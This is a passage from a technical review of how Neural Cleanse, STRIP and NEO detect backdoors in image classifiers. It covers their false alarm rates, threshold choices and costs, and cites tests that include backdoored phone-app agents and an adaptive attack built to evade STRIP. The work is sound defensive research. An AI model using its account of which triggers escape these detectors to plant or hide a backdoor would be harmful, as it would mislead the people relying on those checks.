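The trigger sizes for different classes are also not independent. Several German traffic signs are speed limits that differ only in the number, so if a small pattern can make the model classify other signs as one of them, small patterns may work for the rest too. False alarms would then cluster, with several classes wrongly flagged in some models and none in most. If the 43 traffic signs behaved like ten independent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 21% instead of 63%.

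Xiang and colleagues observed a link of this kind in models with a backdoor that turned automobiles into trucks. The trigger often worked on other classes too, which they attribute to the similarity between those classes and automobiles. The patterns their search found for these classes were therefore close in size to the one for automobiles. The YouTube models might be another example of clustering, although two models are too few to be sure. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 classes in the backdoored version and none in the clean one.

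Skew and clustering make false alarms rarer than the idealised calculation predicts, but a small number of classes makes them more common. The calculation assumes that the spread is known exactly, but Neural Cleanse has to estimate it from the same trigger sizes it tests. For values drawn from a bell curve, this estimate is typically off by about a third with ten values and about 3% with 1,283.

Errors in the estimated spread make a class more likely, on average, to fall below the line. If the estimate is a third too low, the chance rises from 2.3% to 9%. If it is a third too high, the chance falls to 0.4%. The average of the two is almost 5%, about twice the original figure. Xiang and colleagues make the related criticism that, in a model with *K* classes, Neural Cleanse judges the most extreme size against only *K* − 1 others, which may make the verdict unreliable.

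Xiang and colleagues point out that a clean class can also have a small mask if the model already mistakes many images of another class for it, because the search then needs only a small pattern to convert most of the remaining images. They suggest estimating how much this existing confusion reduces the pattern's size and adding that amount back before looking for outliers.

These effects work in different directions and their strength depends on the model, so the threshold of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular false positive rate. The rate has to be measured on clean models.

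### Clean models that Neural Cleanse flagged

*UMD* tested Neural Cleanse at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Neural Cleanse flagged four of ten clean models (40%) trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged 10% of the clean models on GTSRB and on Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

GTSRB produced fewer false alarms than CIFAR-10, although it has 43 classes and the other two datasets have ten each. If the number of classes were decisive, GTSRB should have produced the most. With so few models, the difference between 40% and 10% could be due to chance, but these results show no sign of the steep rise from 21% to 63%.

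Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, got a much worse result on the same traffic signs. They trained ten clean models with MobileNet, a compact network for phones and other small devices. They ran each trigger search three times from different starting points and kept the smallest pattern, so that one bad search would not distort the sizes. At the usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged six of the ten models.

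Six in ten is close to the 63% from the idealised calculation, but this may well be a coincidence, because with only ten models the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. The GTSRB models in *UMD* had the same number of classes and a false positive rate of 10%, but they used a different network design and training procedure.

Evidence from another kind of detector suggests that the training procedure alone can affect whether a clean model is flagged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that, like Neural Cleanse, raises an alarm when its most extreme score is too high. It wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Both models scored only 5–6% above the threshold.

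Tian and colleagues call the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary". As an alternative, they raised the threshold for each dataset and network design until Neural Cleanse flagged no more than 10% of the clean models. These were its detection rates for ordinary backdoors:

| Network design | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% |
| MobileNet | 60% | 70% |

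With false alarms limited to 10%, Neural Cleanse missed none of these backdoors on ResNet-18 but 30–40% of them on MobileNet. Tian and colleagues also tested 36 settings with backdoors designed to be hard to find. Under the same limit, Neural Cleanse detected no backdoors in nine of these settings, eight of which used MobileNet.

A threshold chosen this way is uncertain. With ten clean models, a 10% limit on false alarms allows one, so the two or three clean models with the highest scores determine the threshold. Another ten clean models might give a different threshold and different detection rates. A user with a single downloaded model has no clean models to set a threshold with unless they train some.

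### Whether a false alarm does any harm

Besides the 23 clean classes in the backdoored YouTube model, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged one class in a backdoored model that recognizes 2,622 faces. Wang and colleagues argue that these false positives are not a problem in practice. They say the warning is useful because the flagged classes take smaller input changes to reach than the others, and that repairing those classes does little harm.

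The first part of this argument is somewhat persuasive even for clean models. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made a model classify almost any image as "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that class. A user might well want to know about such a weakness, but Neural Cleanse reports it as a backdoor, and a user who believes the report will suspect the supplier of planting it.

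Wang and colleagues' retraining results suggest that repairing a wrongly flagged class does little harm. To teach a model to ignore a candidate trigger, they took a tenth of the original training images, stamped the trigger on a fifth of these, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them for one pass. When they did this for the wrongly flagged classes, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

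Those two models needed repair anyway, so the false positives only added some classes to repair. For a clean model that is wrongly flagged, the whole repair is unnecessary. If the user discards the model instead, it doesn't matter that repair would have lowered its accuracy only slightly. A user who does want to repair a downloaded model may not have a tenth of its training data.

Repair can sometimes do more harm than this. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) trained 48 clean models and ran their own detector and repair method on them. The detector raised 12 false alarms, and the repairs that followed lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points and at most 4.7. The loss stayed below five points partly because the method discards any version of the model that loses more than that.

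Arazzi and Nocera also applied four older repair methods to clean CIFAR-10 models. NAD and I-BAU lowered accuracy by 20–31 points on average, and one model's accuracy fell below 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Fine-Pruning and ANP left clean models largely intact but were less effective against real backdoors. The trigger still worked on about 32% of images on average after those two repairs, compared with 13% after NAD and 8% after I-BAU.

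## How STRIP flags inputs at a false alarm rate set in advance

STRIP lets the user choose a false positive rate and calculate the threshold from it, whereas a Neural Cleanse user chooses the threshold and can learn its false positive rate only by testing clean models. STRIP's rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, so deciding whether the model has a backdoor takes a further step.

### Blending images and measuring entropy

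When an image arrives, STRIP makes *N* copies of it and blends each with a different image, drawn at random from a set of clean images the user has kept. The model then classifies all the blends. For example, when Gao and colleagues blended an ordinary handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit varied because the second digit interfered with the first. When the 8 carried the trigger, a small square in the corner, the backdoored model classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's target class.

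STRIP measures this effect with Shannon entropy. If the model gives blend *n* a probability *y*ᵢ of belonging to class *i*, the entropy of that prediction is

*H*ₙ = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one class. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, which gives 3.32 for ten classes. The score for the incoming image is the average over all the blends:

*H* = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*_N) / *N*

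STRIP flags the image if this score is at or below the threshold. Here is an invented example with three classes and three blends:

| | Clean image: probabilities | Entropy | Triggered image: probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Blend 2 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Blend 3 | 0.10, 0.00, 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |
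| Average | | 0.88 | | 0.08 |

The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether the blends get different labels, although Gao and colleagues explain the method in terms of labels. Suppose the model put the three blends of a clean image in three different classes, each with a probability of 0.99. The average entropy would be 0.08, the same as for the triggered image, and STRIP could raise a false alarm. Blending usually makes a model less sure as well as changing its answer, but a very confident model may be an exception.

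### Running time

Gao and colleagues measured the extra time on a traffic-sign classifier with *N* = 10. STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds per image, 0.1 to create the blends and 6.0 to classify them. An ordinary prediction took 4.6 milliseconds, so each image took about 2.3 times as long with STRIP. STRIP adds this time to every image, whereas Neural Cleanse runs once per model.

Ten blends were enough on this model to separate all the clean images from all the triggered ones. A user has no triggered images to check this with, so Gao and colleagues recommend increasing *N* until the spread of the clean entropies stops changing much. With few blends, an image's score depends more on which images STRIP drew. The user should therefore set the threshold with the same *N* that STRIP will use later.

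### From a false alarm rate to a threshold

To set the threshold, the user runs STRIP on clean images and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their entropies. Gao and colleagues assume that these entropies follow a normal distribution, so the user can pick the percentile that matches the desired false positive rate. For a rate of 1%, this gives

threshold = mean − 2.33 × standard deviation

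For one MNIST model, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation was 0.074. The formula gives a threshold of 0.024, close to the 0.026 that Gao and colleagues report.

The normal distribution fits some models better than others. For a CIFAR-10 model with a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, it predicts that about two of 2,000 clean images should have an entropy below 0.029, and the lowest observed value was 0.029. For the MNIST model, it predicts that 0.4% of clean digits have an entropy below zero, which is impossible. When Gao and colleagues tried a false positive rate of 0.05% on this model, the threshold was negative, so STRIP could not have flagged anything.

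A user can avoid the assumption by ranking the clean images by entropy. With 1,000 images and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest entropy. This threshold depends on only a few images, so the true rate is only approximately 1% and will usually lie between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety margin to this kind of threshold, so that the actual false alarm rate stays below the chosen limit with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence and 1,000 clean images, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so to guarantee a rate below 5%, the threshold can flag only 0.7% of the calibration images. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take more than 18,000 clean images.

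The proof by Xian and colleagues also requires later clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the same condition applies to STRIP. If a user calibrates STRIP on sharp daytime photographs and later runs it on dark or blurred ones, the entropies may shift, and the false positive rate could rise or fall without the user noticing.

### A separate threshold for each model

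Gao and colleagues count it as an advantage that STRIP's threshold comes from the deployed model itself, whereas Neural Cleanse uses one threshold for all models. They argue that a global threshold may fail because the best threshold can vary between models. They add that finding a good global threshold requires clean and backdoored reference models, and that users who could train those might as well train their own classifier and avoid the risk of receiving a backdoored one.

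STRIP needs a separate entropy threshold for each model. In the original tests, the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate ranged from 0.0235 on MNIST to 0.38 on CIFAR-10. If the entropies are normally distributed, applying the 0.38 threshold to an MNIST model would flag over 99% of clean digits. Even for the two CIFAR-10 models, using the higher threshold for both would raise one model's false positive rate from 1% to about 2.5%.

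The comparison is a little unfair to Neural Cleanse, because its anomaly index already adjusts for the typical mask size in each model. But this isn't always enough, since Tian and colleagues still needed different thresholds for different datasets and network designs.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* offers some support for adjusting to each model. When the researchers rescaled each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models, the two false alarms caused by a lower learning rate disappeared, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

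### The original tests

Gao and colleagues tested five backdoored models, each with 2,000 clean images, 2,000 triggered ones and *N* = 100. The table gives the share of triggered images that STRIP missed at each setting:

| Dataset and trigger | Misses at a 2% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not reported |
| MNIST, heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
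| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the false alarm rate set to 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square, but its average miss rate was still below 1%, as the abstract states. With a deeper network, it missed none of the digits with the square at the same setting.

Some misses are also harmless, because the trigger fails to make the model predict the target class. Gao and colleagues found this in six of ten triggered images that STRIP had accepted on a small CIFAR-10 network.

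Gao and colleagues chose the false positive rates in the table in advance and calculated the thresholds from the mean and standard deviation of the clean images' entropy. They do not report how many clean images fell below those thresholds. They also tested the clean images only on backdoored models, which is why the average clean entropy on CIFAR-10 is 0.97 for one trigger and 1.11 for the other, even though the images contained no trigger. For clean models, they report only accuracy.

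The original paper therefore contains no measured false positive rate for STRIP on a clean model. The rate should still be close to the chosen one if the assumptions about the entropies hold, because the user sets the threshold on whichever model they have.

### Later measurements

*IDEA* (2026) checked whether the chosen rate holds on new clean inputs by testing STRIP on backdoored agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen. For each agent, the researchers ranked the scores of 1,000 clean steps and set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. They then ran STRIP on 1,000 other clean steps and 1,000 triggered ones.

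| Trigger | Measured false positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.1% | 93.7% |
| Pop-up | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Overlay that makes the agent type a set text | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Icon that the agent clicks | 0.4% | 16.9% |
| Faint overlay on the whole screen | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The false positive rate stayed close to 1% or below it, but STRIP was nearly useless against four of the five triggers.

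Accepting more false alarms doesn't necessarily help STRIP catch more triggered images. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) tested STRIP with the false alarm rate set to 1%, 5% and 10% against two attacks, one that warps the image and one whose trigger differs from image to image. STRIP still missed a very large share of triggered images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP to models that label every pixel of an image and found that the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped heavily.

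In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured much higher false positive rates. They used STRIP to look for poisoned images in CIFAR-10 training data, with settings recommended in the original paper. Across ten attacks, it flagged between 0.8% and 29.9% of the clean images, with an average of 16.6%.

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP to check new inputs, but here it checked images the model had already trained on. Models tend to be more confident about such images than about new ones, so a threshold based on new images would be too high for training images. That may explain some of the false alarms.

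### Which clean images have low entropy

Lin and colleagues also made some classes rarer. They kept one CIFAR-10 class at full size and reduced the other nine, then ran STRIP against a BadNets-style attack:

| Size of the largest class relative to the others | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 19.7% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 22.4% | 49.5% |
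| 200 | 20.1% | 18.6% |

They attribute the false alarms to the naturally low entropy of clean images from rare classes. They don't say why the entropy is low, but they give a likely reason when discussing SCALE-UP, a similar detector. A model trained mostly on one class is biased towards that class, so its predictions for altered clean images tend to agree.

This could account for the rise from 10.3% to 18.9%. Beyond that, greater imbalance hardly changed the false positive rate but greatly reduced detection. In the last row, STRIP was slightly more likely to flag a clean image than a triggered one.

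If false alarms do concentrate in rare classes, a low overall rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose one traffic sign makes up 2% of the images and accounts for all the false alarms. With an overall false positive rate of 1%, STRIP would flag half the images of that sign.

The task and the network also affect how far apart clean and triggered inputs are in entropy. Clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.19, compared with about 1 for CIFAR-10 images, so clean digits were closer to triggered ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn the features of each class more accurately, which makes them more sensitive to blending, so clean images would rarely have low entropy.

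STRIP can also fail when entropy is high for both clean and triggered images. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested it on models trained to perform well on every group in the data, including small ones. This training uses strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, and it left the models unsure about both kinds of image. No threshold caught the triggered images without also flagging clean ones.

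### From flagged images to a verdict on the model

With the false alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP flags about 20 of 2,000 clean images, whether or not the model has a backdoor. If one flagged image were enough to classify a model as backdoored, practically every clean model tested this way would be misclassified.

Zhang and colleagues ran STRIP on each of their public models with 2,000 clean images and reported that it flagged none of the models. They write that STRIP classifies a model as backdoored if the entropy is low, but they give no rule for combining the results from different images. They can't have set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on each model and then flagged any model with at least one alarm, because that would have flagged nearly all of them.

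A more sensible rule is to classify a model as backdoored only if it produces more alarms than chance would explain. If the input-level false alarm rate is exactly 1% and the alarms are independent, a clean model has less than a 1% chance of producing 32 or more alarms from 2,000 images, so a threshold of 32 would keep the model-level false positive rate below 1%.

However, this rule flags nearly 40% of clean models as backdoored if the actual false alarm rate per input is 1.5%. It also misses attackers who rarely use their trigger, since five triggered images add only five alarms to the 20 false ones.

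Alternatively, the user could lower the threshold until a single alarm is strong evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 2,000 images at 1%, the false alarm rate per image would have to be about one in 200,000. For all five models in the original tests, the normal distribution puts the threshold for that rate below zero. Setting the threshold by ranking clean images instead would take several hundred thousand of them.

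The predicted classes of the flagged images can also help reveal a backdoor, because a trigger sends every image to the same class. If 20 false alarms are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has about two. Five triggered images would raise one class to about seven, and a clean model would have a class with that many false alarms only about 4% of the time. But a model that favours one class might produce the same pattern without a backdoor, so the user would first have to learn how its false alarms are usually spread across the classes.

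*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) takes a more direct approach. Its detector calculates a statistic for the whole classifier and calibrates the verdict using that statistic, so it has no alarms about individual inputs to combine.

Gao and colleagues describe one check on the model itself, to counter attackers who know about STRIP. To simulate such an attack, they trained a model to give random labels to blends of triggered images. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended images, but clean and triggered images now had similar entropies. The clean entropies were all above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, and no longer followed a normal distribution. They propose treating such a distribution as a sign of a malicious model.

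The STRIP paper doesn't specify how abnormal the entropy distribution must be for a model to fail the check, or report how often clean models would fail. The results in *Like Oil and Water* suggest that some might, since strong regularisation can also produce high entropies.

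## How NEO locates and confirms a trigger in an image

Like STRIP, NEO examines each image as it arrives, but it uses only the model's predicted label, not the probabilities behind it. It raises an alarm only if a small region of the image passes two tests. NEO covers the region in one test and pastes it onto clean images in the other.

### Covering parts of the image

NEO first chooses a colour for the cover. It sorts the image's pixels into three groups of similar colours with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and takes the average colour of the largest group, which Udeshi and colleagues call the dominant colour. A cover the same colour as the trigger would not hide it, but a small trigger is unlikely to have the dominant colour. A cover in this colour also makes the image resemble the original.

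NEO then places a rectangle of this colour at 400 random positions, one at a time, and runs the model on each altered image. It records the positions where the label changes. Covering the yellow square on a triggered stop sign, for example, should change the label from "speed limit" back to "stop".

A changed label doesn't prove that the image has a trigger, because the rectangle may have covered a feature the model uses to classify the image. If it hides the 8 on a clean 80 km/h sign, the model may predict a different speed limit. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) give the same warning in *Beyond Small Patches* about their own detector, which also covers regions and checks whether the label changes.

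### Pasting the covered pixels onto clean images

For each recorded position, NEO copies the pixels under the cover and pastes them at the same position on a check set of clean images. In a backdoored model, a pasted yellow square changes the label of most clean stop signs, while a piece of an ordinary sign usually has little effect on other pictures. NEO confirms the trigger only if the share of check images whose label changes exceeds a threshold.

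After the first confirmation, NEO stores the position and stops searching. On every later image it covers only that position and repeats the pasting test if the label changes.

NEO also replaces the label of a flagged image with the one the model gives when the region is covered. In a test on 547 stop signs that all carried the yellow square, this raised accuracy from 5% to 74%, compared with 92% on the same signs without the trigger. On a clean image that the model labeled correctly, a false alarm always makes the label wrong, because NEO raises an alarm only when covering the region changes the label.

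### How many false alarms the second test removes

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on three backdoored models, with 450 clean images and 50 triggered ones for each. The arrows show the rates before and after the pasting test:

| Model | Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.8 | 3.33% → 1.77% | 80% → 76% |
| Faces | 0.475 | 8.67% → 0% | 86% → 86% |
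| MNIST digits | 0.9 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

The benefit was greatest on faces, where the pasting test removed all 39 false alarms and kept all 43 correct ones. Udeshi and colleagues think digits are easier because the images are simple and most of the information is in the centre, while triggers are usually near the edge. Zero false positives in 450 clean images is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 0.7%.

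Before NEO, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) used the pasting test in *SentiNet* on regions that strongly influence the model's prediction. They warn that a large patch can change labels just by hiding the object underneath, so they also paste a patch of the same shape filled with random noise and measure how confident the model remains. If the noise disrupts the model too, the content of the original patch may not be responsible for the changed labels. NEO has no such control, so it is more likely to confirm false alarms when the cover is large.

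SentiNet also counts only the check images that take on the suspect image's label. The NEO paper describes a similar rule in its text, but its pseudocode counts any change of label, which makes false confirmations more likely. Even with its stricter rule and the noise control, SentiNet flagged an average of 4.6% of clean inputs and detected 96.2% of malicious ones.

### Which images to paste onto

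In one of the NEO paper's two accounts of the check set, the set contains images of all classes. Udeshi and colleagues found that this version could not detect a backdoor that works on only one source class, because pasting the trigger onto images of other classes often has no effect.

In the other account, the check set contains only images of the class that the model predicts after NEO covers part of the image. This version of NEO detected such a backdoor in all 100 triggered digits and in 91 of 100 triggered CIFAR-10 images.

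However, the second version may confirm more false alarms when classes look alike. Suppose covering the 8 on a clean 80 km/h sign makes the model predict 30 km/h. NEO would then paste the 8 onto 30 km/h signs, and the model might classify most of them as 80 km/h. The same patch would change far fewer labels in a check set with all kinds of signs. Udeshi and colleagues tested the second version against this backdoor with triggered images only, so they could not tell whether false alarms increased.

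### Choosing the threshold

To choose the threshold, Udeshi and colleagues measure how often an ordinary patch changes a label:

1. Pick a random clean image and cut out a patch the size of the cover, at a random position.
2. Paste the patch at that position on 1,000 random clean images and record the share whose label changes.
3. Repeat this ten times and take the average, *R*.
4. Choose a threshold far above *R* but below 1 − *R*.

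If random patches change 5% of labels on average, the threshold should be well above 5% and below 95%. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't determine the best value in this range. They don't report *R* for their three models or explain why they chose 0.8, 0.475 and 0.9 within the permitted ranges. The threshold for faces, 0.475, allows NEO to confirm a trigger that changes fewer than half of the check images, although they elsewhere describe the requirement as a majority.

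Unlike STRIP's threshold, NEO's does not correspond to a chosen false positive rate. An average over ten patches is a poor guide to the rare patches that change nearly every label, which cause the false alarms. The ten patches are also random, whereas NEO pastes only patches that already affected the prediction for the image they came from. These probably influence other images more too, so *R* may underestimate how often labels change in real use.

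A user could instead run both of NEO's tests on clean images and raise the threshold until NEO flags an acceptably small share of them. That would measure the false positive rate directly, but NEO is slow on clean images.

### Why the rate may differ on a clean model

The NEO paper measures false positive rates only on backdoored models, and NEO follows a different course on clean ones.

In the main tests, the 50 triggered images were scattered at random among the 450 clean ones, so on average about nine clean images would come before the first triggered one. If NEO followed the published algorithm, it searched roughly that many clean images at 400 positions each and checked almost all the rest at the single stored position. On a clean model, every image gets the full search, so each has many more chances to cause a false alarm.

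A clean model, however, has no backdoor for an ordinary patch to activate. Some of the eight false alarms on traffic signs may have come from clean images with something like a yellow square in the right place, though Udeshi and colleagues don't examine them. Only tests on clean models can show which effect is stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.0% for NEO on their clean models.

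When NEO falsely confirms a trigger during the search, it stores the wrong position and never searches again. If the model does have a backdoor, NEO will then miss the trigger unless it lies at the stored position.

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently tested NEO on CIFAR-10 models with eight kinds of backdoor. They say they fixed the false positive rate at 5%, but their other figures imply different rates. For five of the backdoors, every alarm was correct, so there were no false positives, and for two others the rate was about 2–3%.

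For the eighth, whose trigger can appear anywhere in the image, NEO must have flagged about two-thirds of the clean images, though it flagged only 36% of the triggered ones. Pang and colleagues don't explain this result. A model trained to respond to a small patch in any position may also respond to many ordinary patches, but that is a guess.

### What a clean model costs

Udeshi and colleagues report a processing time as low as 4.4 milliseconds per image, including the model's own prediction. This figure comes from the fastest of their nine timing runs, in which NEO processed 500 images of digits in 2.20 seconds. The first image with a trigger came about 50 images into the run, and once NEO had found the trigger, it processed the remaining 450 images in almost no time.

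A clean model never gives NEO a real trigger to find, so the search starts again with every image. The paper's timings make it possible to estimate the cost. Each run had 500 images, and the first triggered one came after about 50, 250 or 400 of them. Dividing the search time by the number of images before the first trigger gives these approximate times per clean image:

| Model | First trigger after 50 images | After 250 | After 400 |
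|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 132 s | 79 s | 82 s |
| Faces | 40 s | 23 s | 23 s |
| MNIST digits | 0.04 s | 0.37 s | 0.35 s |

A clean traffic-sign image therefore takes roughly 80 to 130 seconds, or about 18,000 to 30,000 times the advertised figure. Checking 1,000 such images would take 22 to 37 hours on the same computer, which had eight processors and an Nvidia Tesla P4 graphics card. Even for digits, the time implied by the two slower runs is about 80 times the advertised figure.

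The estimates assume that NEO detected the first triggered image. If it missed that image and continued searching, the true time per clean image would be somewhat lower. Some of this time may also be avoidable, because the published pseudocode recalculates the dominant colour for each of the 400 positions, although once per image would be enough.

Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes longer when the first triggered image arrives later. They argue that this shouldn't matter in practice, because an attacker who has planted a backdoor will want to use it soon, but that argument applies only to backdoored models. They also report that NEO increases running time by an average of 29%, but all 500 images in that test carried a trigger, which is the most favourable case for NEO.

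Pang and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per image for NEO and 0.18 seconds for STRIP on the same graphics card. Their version of NEO tries 100 positions instead of 400. A delay of several seconds would rule out NEO for a car that has to react to traffic signs, and even with a clean model, a user would face that delay on every image.

### The triggers that NEO misses

NEO assumes that the trigger fits inside a small square and appears at the same place in every triggered image. This assumption keeps false alarms low, because the pasting test rejects any region that doesn't affect most other images from the same position. It also leads NEO to miss several kinds of backdoor:

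- **Triggers spread over the whole image.** No small rectangle can cover a faint pattern blended across a photograph. Udeshi and colleagues state that NEO isn't designed for these triggers.
- **Triggers that differ from image to image.** Covering part of such a trigger may restore the right label, but the copied pixels are unlikely to work on other images, so NEO would reject a correct alarm.
- **Triggers that move.** Once NEO has stored a position, it ignores the rest of the image.

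Small changes to an ordinary trigger caused fewer problems. When Udeshi and colleagues made the trigger half transparent, NEO detected it in all 100 digits and in 86 of 100 CIFAR-10 images. When two different triggers led to the same target class, NEO detected them in 100% of the digits and 96% of the CIFAR-10 images. These tests didn't include clean images either, so they give no false positive rates.

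The user must also choose the cover's size. The NEO paper gives no method for this, and according to TrojanZoo's documentation for *input_filtering*, NEO assumes the defender knows the trigger's size. If the cover is too small, part of the trigger remains visible. If it is too large, false alarms become more likely because the cover hides more of what the model uses to classify the image, and the pasted patch hides more of each check image.

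Even a cover of the right size may miss the trigger by chance. A 3 × 3 square can occupy 900 positions in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. If NEO tries 100 random positions, it has about a 10% chance of covering a 3 × 3 trigger exactly. If a cover that is off by one pixel horizontally or vertically also works, the chance rises to about 43%.

Pang and colleagues found detection rates of 23–36% for seven of their eight backdoors, within this range. Luck in the search may therefore explain much of the gap between their results and the 76–100% in the original paper. Trying 400 positions would raise the chance of an exact hit to about 36%, but would take four times as much computation per clean image.

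Later detectors still cover regions of the image but relax some of these assumptions. *Beyond Small Patches* describes TRIM, which divides the image into segments of any shape and fills each one with plausible content instead of a flat colour, so it can handle irregular triggers and ones that move.

TRIM needs no clean images and has no pasting test. It excludes large segments to limit false alarms, since these are likely to be the main object or the background. It then flags any remaining segment that changes the label. A small but important detail in a clean image, such as the 8 on a speed-limit sign, could still pass this filter and cause a false alarm.

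## The three detectors tested on public models

The original papers on STRIP and NEO give no false positive rate for clean models, and the original test of Neural Cleanse included only five clean models. In October 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran all three detectors on image classifiers that other people had trained and put online. STRIP and NEO flagged none of the models, while Neural Cleanse flagged about one in five of those trained on one dataset and one in seven of those trained on another.

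### The models

SecurityNet, the model collection used in the test, contains 910 classifiers spanning 220 network designs and 42 training datasets. Zhang and colleagues picked datasets from Kaggle and Papers with Code, a website that links papers to their code, then looked for published models trained on them. They also searched for models from recent papers at ten leading conferences. They left out duplicates, files that would not load and models with extremely low accuracy.

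Of the 910 models, 245 are "security models", which came from research on attacks and defences. The other 665 are "benchmark models", most of them trained to be as accurate as possible. Zhang and colleagues ran the detectors only on benchmark models, because they think these are very unlikely to have backdoors. They also excluded from the collection the deliberately backdoored models that accompany some research papers.

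They used public models because security researchers usually train their own and rarely put as much work into it as people competing for accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, the models in well-known papers on two other kinds of attack averaged 69.0% accuracy, while the benchmark models averaged 78.5%. On CIFAR-10, two recent papers used models with 79% and 77% accuracy, while the benchmark models reached 92–97%.

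Trigger search is slow, so Zhang and colleagues limited the test to benchmark models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. Both datasets have ten classes and 32 × 32 pixel images.

### Settings and results

Zhang and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search for 50 epochs, or passes through the images, and kept the default threshold for the anomaly index. They gave STRIP 2,000 clean test images per model and blended each image with ten others. NEO also received 2,000 clean test images. It covered 200 random 4 × 4 pixel regions in each image and confirmed a trigger if pasting the region onto other images changed more than 80% of their labels. A confirmed trigger in one image was enough to classify the whole model as backdoored.

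| Detector | CIFAR-10 models flagged | SVHN models flagged | Run time for one CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20.9% | 13.7% | 802.1 s |
| STRIP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.1 s |
| NEO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.0 s |

The 20.9% rate is almost the same as the 21% that the idealised multiple-comparison calculation gives for ten classes. This is probably a coincidence, since SVHN also has ten classes and its rate was only 13.7%.

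The test included no backdoored models, so it did not measure detection rates. Raising Neural Cleanse's threshold from 2 to 3 would probably have removed some of its false alarms, but this test can't show how many real backdoors the higher threshold would have missed.

### How many models the percentages cover

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many CIFAR-10 and SVHN models they tested. The count is also missing from the version they published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, which has the same percentages, and from the project's website and the README in its code repository.

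If each model counted once, the test covered at least 43 CIFAR-10 models and 51 SVHN models. These are the smallest groups in which a whole number of flagged models rounds to the reported percentages, with nine of 43 giving 20.9% and seven of 51 giving 13.7%. The maximum is harder to determine, but in another experiment the team used 389 benchmark models from five datasets, including these two.

If the counts were as low as 9 of 43 and 7 of 51, the underlying false positive rate could be from about 10% to 36% on CIFAR-10 and from about 6% to 26% on SVHN. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the datasets could be due to chance. Even rates of about 10% and 6% would be too high for a user to ignore.

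The ranges also assume that the models are independent. Many of the benchmark models come from software libraries that offer many network designs trained on the same dataset, and the most common designs are ResNet and its close relatives. Models from the same library may also share training code. If such models tend to pass or fail together, the ranges are too narrow.

### Were the alarms false?

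Zhang and colleagues looked at the masks and patterns of the candidate triggers and concluded that every alarm was false. They show two examples. In the SVHN model, the mask is clearly shaped like an 8. In the CIFAR-10 model, the mask traces the outline of a bird, the class that Neural Cleanse had flagged. Both masks cover the main parts of the picture, and Zhang and colleagues consider them too large to be real triggers.

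Neural Cleanse can flag a large mask because it compares masks only with others from the same model. Suppose a model's median mask covers 200 of the 1,024 pixels, with a median absolute deviation of 20. A mask of 120 pixels then has an anomaly index of 2.7, well above the threshold, although it covers 12% of the image.

Dismissing every alarm with a large mask would mean missing some real backdoors. In the original tests, Neural Cleanse could detect planted squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels on images of this size, and a trigger that large can leave a large mask. Zhang and colleagues don't report the sizes of the masks they rejected or say how small a mask must be to count as a trigger.

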